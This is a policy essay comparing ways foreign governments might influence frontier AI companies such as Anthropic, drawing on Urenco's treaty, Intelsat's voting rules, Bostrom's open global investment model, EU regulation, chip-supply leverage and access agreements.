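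A request from Britain is now testing which decisions the treaty controls and which are left to the shareholders. In UK Parliament's *Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2024), the government said it was exploring how to make reactor fuel for defence again. On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that Britain had formally asked for its help. The fuel is for submarines, whose reactors use weapons-grade uranium. The treaty forbids the joint company to make such uranium for nuclear weapons, but does not mention submarine reactors.

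The other governments probably cannot use the treaty to stop Britain from building a separate military plant, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026). They might be able to stop it as owners, because the centrifuges would come from a manufacturer that Urenco and the French company Orano own equally. The Netherlands, Germany or France could tell its representatives there to vote against supplying them. The Panel expected the three governments to agree to the supply, and the Dutch foreign minister had already told parliament that Urenco was obliged to cooperate.

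Some German politicians think Berlin has a treaty veto. In August, taz's *Deutscher Urananreicherer* reported that Mareike Hermeier, a Left party member of parliament, had pointed to the unanimity rule. But the committee's power over exports covers transfers outside the three countries, and the plant would be in Britain. Article IV may offer a better argument, since it bars members from using information received under the treaty outside the joint project unless they agree otherwise.

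Germany now appears to want shares as well. Three unnamed sources told Reuters that it plans to buy RWE and E.ON's combined one-third stake in Urenco to gain influence over European nuclear deterrence (*L'Allemagne envisagerait de racheter les participations de RWE et d'E.ON*). The purchase could cost up to €4 billion and is unlikely to close before mid-2027. If the sources are right, Berlin believes that a third of the votes would give it more influence than its committee seat alone. It may also want to keep out other buyers. RWE has long wanted to sell, and E.ON's chief executive has said his company could consider a sale only with the government's consent, according to Käckenhoff and Hansen (2026), in *Medien*.

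A similar committee for Anthropic could give Singapore a veto over which countries received Claude, and require Anthropic to serve Singaporean customers. The United States would have to agree to both. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands accepted mutual vetoes when all three had centrifuge programmes to contribute, whereas Singapore can offer Anthropic money, which is also available from many other investors.

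### How Intelsat weighted its votes

Intelsat, founded in 1964 to build a worldwide satellite network, tied each member's votes to its investment. Comsat, the company that represented the United States, started with 61 per cent of the votes. Western European members had 30.5 per cent between them, and Canada, Australia and Japan had the remaining 8.5 per cent.

Important decisions needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share of the vote, or 73.5 per cent at the start. Comsat, the largest member, could therefore block any of them but could not pass one alone. The Western Europeans could also block a decision if they all opposed it, because everyone else had only 69.5 per cent. No single European country had enough votes to block one alone.

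Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 reduced American control. They tied each member's investment, and so its votes on the board, to how much it used the network, and capped any one member's votes at 40 per cent. A major decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, regardless of their share of the votes. A member with 40 per cent could defeat a proposal under the first rule, since the others had only 60 per cent, but they could still pass it under the second if nearly all of them agreed. Governments also met in an assembly where each had one vote.

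Votes in Intelsat depended on investment, but the treaty stopped the largest investor from using its votes to decide everything. Anthropic's founders face no such limit, and using Claude earns no votes in the company. Under Intelsat's rules, a country whose companies spent heavily on Claude would have had to invest more and would have received more votes in return.

Even under these rules, the United States had power that other members could not vote away, because it had the rockets to launch satellites. When France and Germany wanted to launch Symphonie, a communications satellite, in the early 1970s, the United States agreed to launch it only if they did not use it commercially. European governments then paid for a rocket of their own, Ariane. The Soviet Union and its allies had built a rival network, Intersputnik. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

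### Bostrom's open global investment model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wants to involve foreign states mainly through ordinary company shares. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes how this could work for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he roughly means AI capable enough to transform the economy and national security. His model allows for one leading company or several, in any country, but his main example is a single listed American company.

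Under one proposal, people and sovereign wealth funds around the world would buy shares in a frontier AI company, including investors from rival countries such as China. No country could own more than a fixed share, perhaps 20 per cent. Charities with a mission to benefit humanity would ideally own a significant part. The American government would still regulate the company, and could stop it from releasing an unsafe model or developing a more advanced one. The government would promise, preferably in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell.

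Bostrom expects property rights to be more durable than a new institution designed in a hurry. Investors in many countries, including politically powerful Americans, would have a personal reason to defend the company against seizure. Rival governments would have a lawful way to share in the profits, which might make them slightly less eager to race or sabotage the project.

#### Share classes

Bostrom suggests three share classes with the same claim on profits but different voting rights. Each Class A share would carry one vote, each Class B share ten and each Class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A shares, but Classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that accepted a common framework for responsible AI, with Class C going to the founders and other key parties.

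Suppose a company has 100 shares, of which the founders own one Class C share and the other 99 are Class A. The founders would have 1,000 of the 1,099 votes, and a state that owned 20 Class A shares would have 1.8 per cent. If the state joined the framework, accepted its new obligations and exchanged its shares for Class B, it would have 15.6 per cent of the votes. The founders would still have 78 per cent and could win every vote.

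Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration and says that voting rights should ideally be spread widely. But he also wants founders to be able to protect the company's mission, and the two aims conflict. Anthropic's listing favoured the founders. No frontier AI company, including Anthropic, is known to give shareholders extra votes because their country has accepted safety rules.

#### A halt that several countries control

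Another part of the plan would let foreign governments jointly shut down American data centres. Each of *M* countries would regularly send messages signed with its own secret cryptographic key. The data centres would run only while they received messages from at least *N* countries, so a shutdown would require *M* − *N* + 1 countries to stop sending them.

If the data centres need messages from at least four of nine countries to keep running, six countries would have to stop sending to shut them down. Bostrom intends the scheme to protect investors if the American government tries to seize the company, but six governments could also use it to demand a safety test. The United States could prevent the shutdown by getting any four of the nine to keep sending, or by removing the device from data centres on its own territory.

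No frontier AI company is publicly known to have installed such a system. The Pentagon already feared that Anthropic might build refusals into Claude, so it would be very unlikely to accept a supplier whose model a foreign state could switch off.

#### Promises and overseas data centres

The US government has not taken any foreign state's AI shares, which is consistent with Bostrom's prediction that broad ownership discourages seizure. But eighteen months is a short time to test this, and the government had easier ways to control the companies. It has also not made the promise Bostrom wants, and the stakes it has taken in other companies since his paper appeared in 2025 suggest it is moving away from making one.

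Influential investors did not prevent the Pentagon's blacklist either, and a warning from one of them, Amazon, led to the June export order. An investor may want the share price to rise but care more about its other interests.

Bostrom would place data centres, and perhaps copies of the models' weights, in several countries so that no government could seize everything. OpenAI's planned site in Abu Dhabi follows part of this idea, although it was planned to secure capital and electricity. But the company might need export licences from the same government that the overseas assets are meant to restrain.

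Bostrom's model would give foreign states both a share of the profits and a say in how the company develops AI. American investment policy, which welcomes passive stakes from any country, accepts only the profit-sharing.

#### Six channels of influence

Bostrom lists six ways for other governments to influence the company.

| Channel | Experience in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buying shares, with votes and profits | State funds bought shares in several companies, but none could decide an ordinary vote at a company with a controlling holder |
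| Regulating AI products at home | The European Union put binding duties on model developers; most other countries relied on weaker rules |
| Suing a public benefit corporation in American courts | No state fund is publicly known to have tried, and only shareholders with large enough stakes may sue to enforce the balancing duty |
| Diplomacy and economic pressure on the United States | Abu Dhabi obtained chips in a wider bargain; Emmanuel Macron pressed for access to Anthropic's models |
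| International agreements on AI or on the company's independence | No agreement protecting foreign shareholders in AI companies specifically is publicly known |
| Seizing data centres or other assets on their territory | No host is publicly known to have seized any from a frontier AI company |

Foreign states can use regulation, diplomacy and international agreements without owning shares. They could still use all three if the American government owned the company outright, and diplomacy might become simpler because they would deal directly with the owner. Shareholding mostly adds the ability to vote and sue, which have been the weakest channels of influence so far.

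### Objections to the model and Bostrom's replies

Bostrom concedes that a foreign shareholder might profit from an AI system that its own country is not allowed to use. He expects that the host government may restrict exports of the best systems for military reasons, and that countries able to compete, such as China, may build their own even if they own American shares and trust American promises. The June order confirmed his expectation about export restrictions within a year. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the businesses and governments in allied countries that lost access had no remedy under their contracts.

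Bostrom replies that critics should compare his model with realistic alternatives. If the United States nationalised AGI development, it would exclude about 96 per cent of the world's population from ownership, and could restrict exports just as easily. Foreign states would then get neither the technology nor the profits, and would have more reason to build a rival.

Bostrom also makes a rough comparison using the Gini coefficient, which is zero if everyone owns the same amount and approaches one if a single person owns everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's stock ownership. A national project owned equally by all Americans and by nobody else would have a coefficient of 0.96. The true gap may be wider, since governments would collect much of the profit from widely held companies as tax. But much of that tax would go to the host country, and Bostrom accepts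 that this gives other states a reason to prefer an organisation like Intelsat.

The reply is persuasive about money but much less so about control. A national project that excluded foreigners would have given Singapore none of GIC's gain from Anthropic, but a fund that cannot change a decision has hardly more control than one without a vote. The Gini calculation does not capture this problem because it treats each share as an equal amount of influence. People in poor countries would also own very little, and the foreign states known to have bought large stakes are all rich. Bostrom suggests that governments and charities could buy shares on poorer people's behalf, but they would first need the money.

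Some researchers would give governments a more direct role. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar have proposed Intelsat as a model for AGI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that the United States and its allies train the most advanced models in a joint project with companies. Belfield thought this could be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to large technology companies or one state, and that access to scarce chips would persuade countries to join.

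Bostrom thinks such projects would take too long, need enormous public funding and struggle to keep secrets with staff from many countries. Belfield also expected that his proposed institutions might take years or decades to build. Bostrom's model has the advantage of speed, since shares are already on sale. But the parts that would give foreign governments more than profit, such as a promise not to force them to sell or a shared power to halt the data centres, need American consent as much as a treaty does.

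Fast progress could also weaken the foreign shareholders' position. Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to fall behind and suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, or officials working inside the company. Either arrangement might make the company safer, but American officials would learn about problems and influence decisions long before foreign shareholders could vote.

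### Regulating the home market

The European Union has some power over AI companies because they want to sell there. Its AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that carry "systemic risk", such as the risk of helping people build biological weapons. The act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide turnover. Three per cent of Anthropic's revenue from the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion.

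Few other governments have gone as far. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that regulate AI but have no frontier developer of their own. Only 22 per cent of the provisions it lists were in binding law. Outside the EU, none required developers to evaluate their models.

Researchers disagree about whether European rules change models elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues describe one argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and write extra risk reports for Europe, so other countries gain little. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that training a separate European version would cost too much. Both can be right about different rules. A company could file a risk assessment only in the EU. If it had to train a model to refuse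 dangerous requests, it would probably sell the safer version everywhere, though it could also add a separate filter for European users or release the model later in Europe.

Anton Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that repeated delays have weakened the act and that enforcing it against American developers is politically fragile. He would prefer that countries without a frontier company focus on domestic use of AI models. His doubts about enforcement are reasonable, especially if Washington threatens to retaliate. But the EU can legally demand information about a model's risks, while a state fund that asked Anthropic for similar information could face a CFIUS review.

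States can use regulation to block a model more easily than to obtain one. The EU can forbid the sale of a model in Europe, but it cannot make Anthropic release one there or make the Commerce Department license it. The AI Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it gives Europe no say over the Pentagon's contracts. Small markets have even less power. If Singapore imposed expensive tests, a company might stop selling there.

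### Supplying a part that no one else makes

According to Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, the Netherlands has leverage because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government can use this leverage without owning ASML because it decides on the company's export licences. Taiwan has a similar advantage through TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia and others.

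The Netherlands and Taiwan would find it hard to use their power over the chip supply for a narrow demand. Suppose the Netherlands threatened to withhold ASML's chipmaking machines unless Dutch hospitals kept access to Claude. Chipmakers could keep using the machines they have, so Anthropic might not notice a shortage for years. ASML would lose sales immediately, and the United States could retaliate by withholding American parts that the machines need. Taiwan also relies on American support against China. Both governments could use their position more easily while negotiating a long-term agreement than during a sudden shutdown.

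A country can also lose a valuable company before realising how much it is worth. Chatham House regards Google's 2014 purchase of the British laboratory DeepMind, for more than $500 million, as a major strategic loss for Britain. It advises governments to review foreign purchases of important AI companies and to concentrate on one or two specialities.

Testing expertise is a cheaper speciality for a state to develop. Britain's AI Security Institute helped to examine Fable 5 and, in return for its specialists' work, learned about the model's dangers. But a company can usually end a voluntary arrangement, and Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the testing bodies in their sample had the power to act on their findings.

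### Negotiating guaranteed access

Chatham House recommends that countries offer a speciality of theirs in exchange for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models or computing power. It says countries that align themselves with the United States should also get the terms in writing, including when either side may suspend them. It describes the United Arab Emirates as having negotiated from strength, using its money, energy and location, but warns that any junior partner is vulnerable if the stronger country's priorities change.

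The Treaty of Almelo offers a possible model for such an agreement. An AI version could require an American company to serve customers in the partner country if that country paid for the extra computing power. The American government would also have to sign it and promise not to block the service without notice. Thirty days' notice would have protected users from the June order, which lasted 18 days. But Washington would almost certainly insist on an exception for emergencies, and it considered the June order urgent. The wording of that exception would therefore matter more than the promise itself.

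The partner would also need something to withhold if the United States broke the agreement. The Netherlands could withhold further supplies of chipmaking machines, and Abu Dhabi could withhold electricity and data centres. A state fund could withhold only future investment.

Countries with less to offer could negotiate together. Chatham House suggests that Nordic countries pool money and cold-climate sites for data centres, or that Gulf states pool energy. A group can ask for better terms and is harder to isolate, but its members have to agree on what they want. Singapore and Japan have the expertise to use several suppliers instead. This costs more than relying on one company, but a single export order is less likely to cut off all of them.
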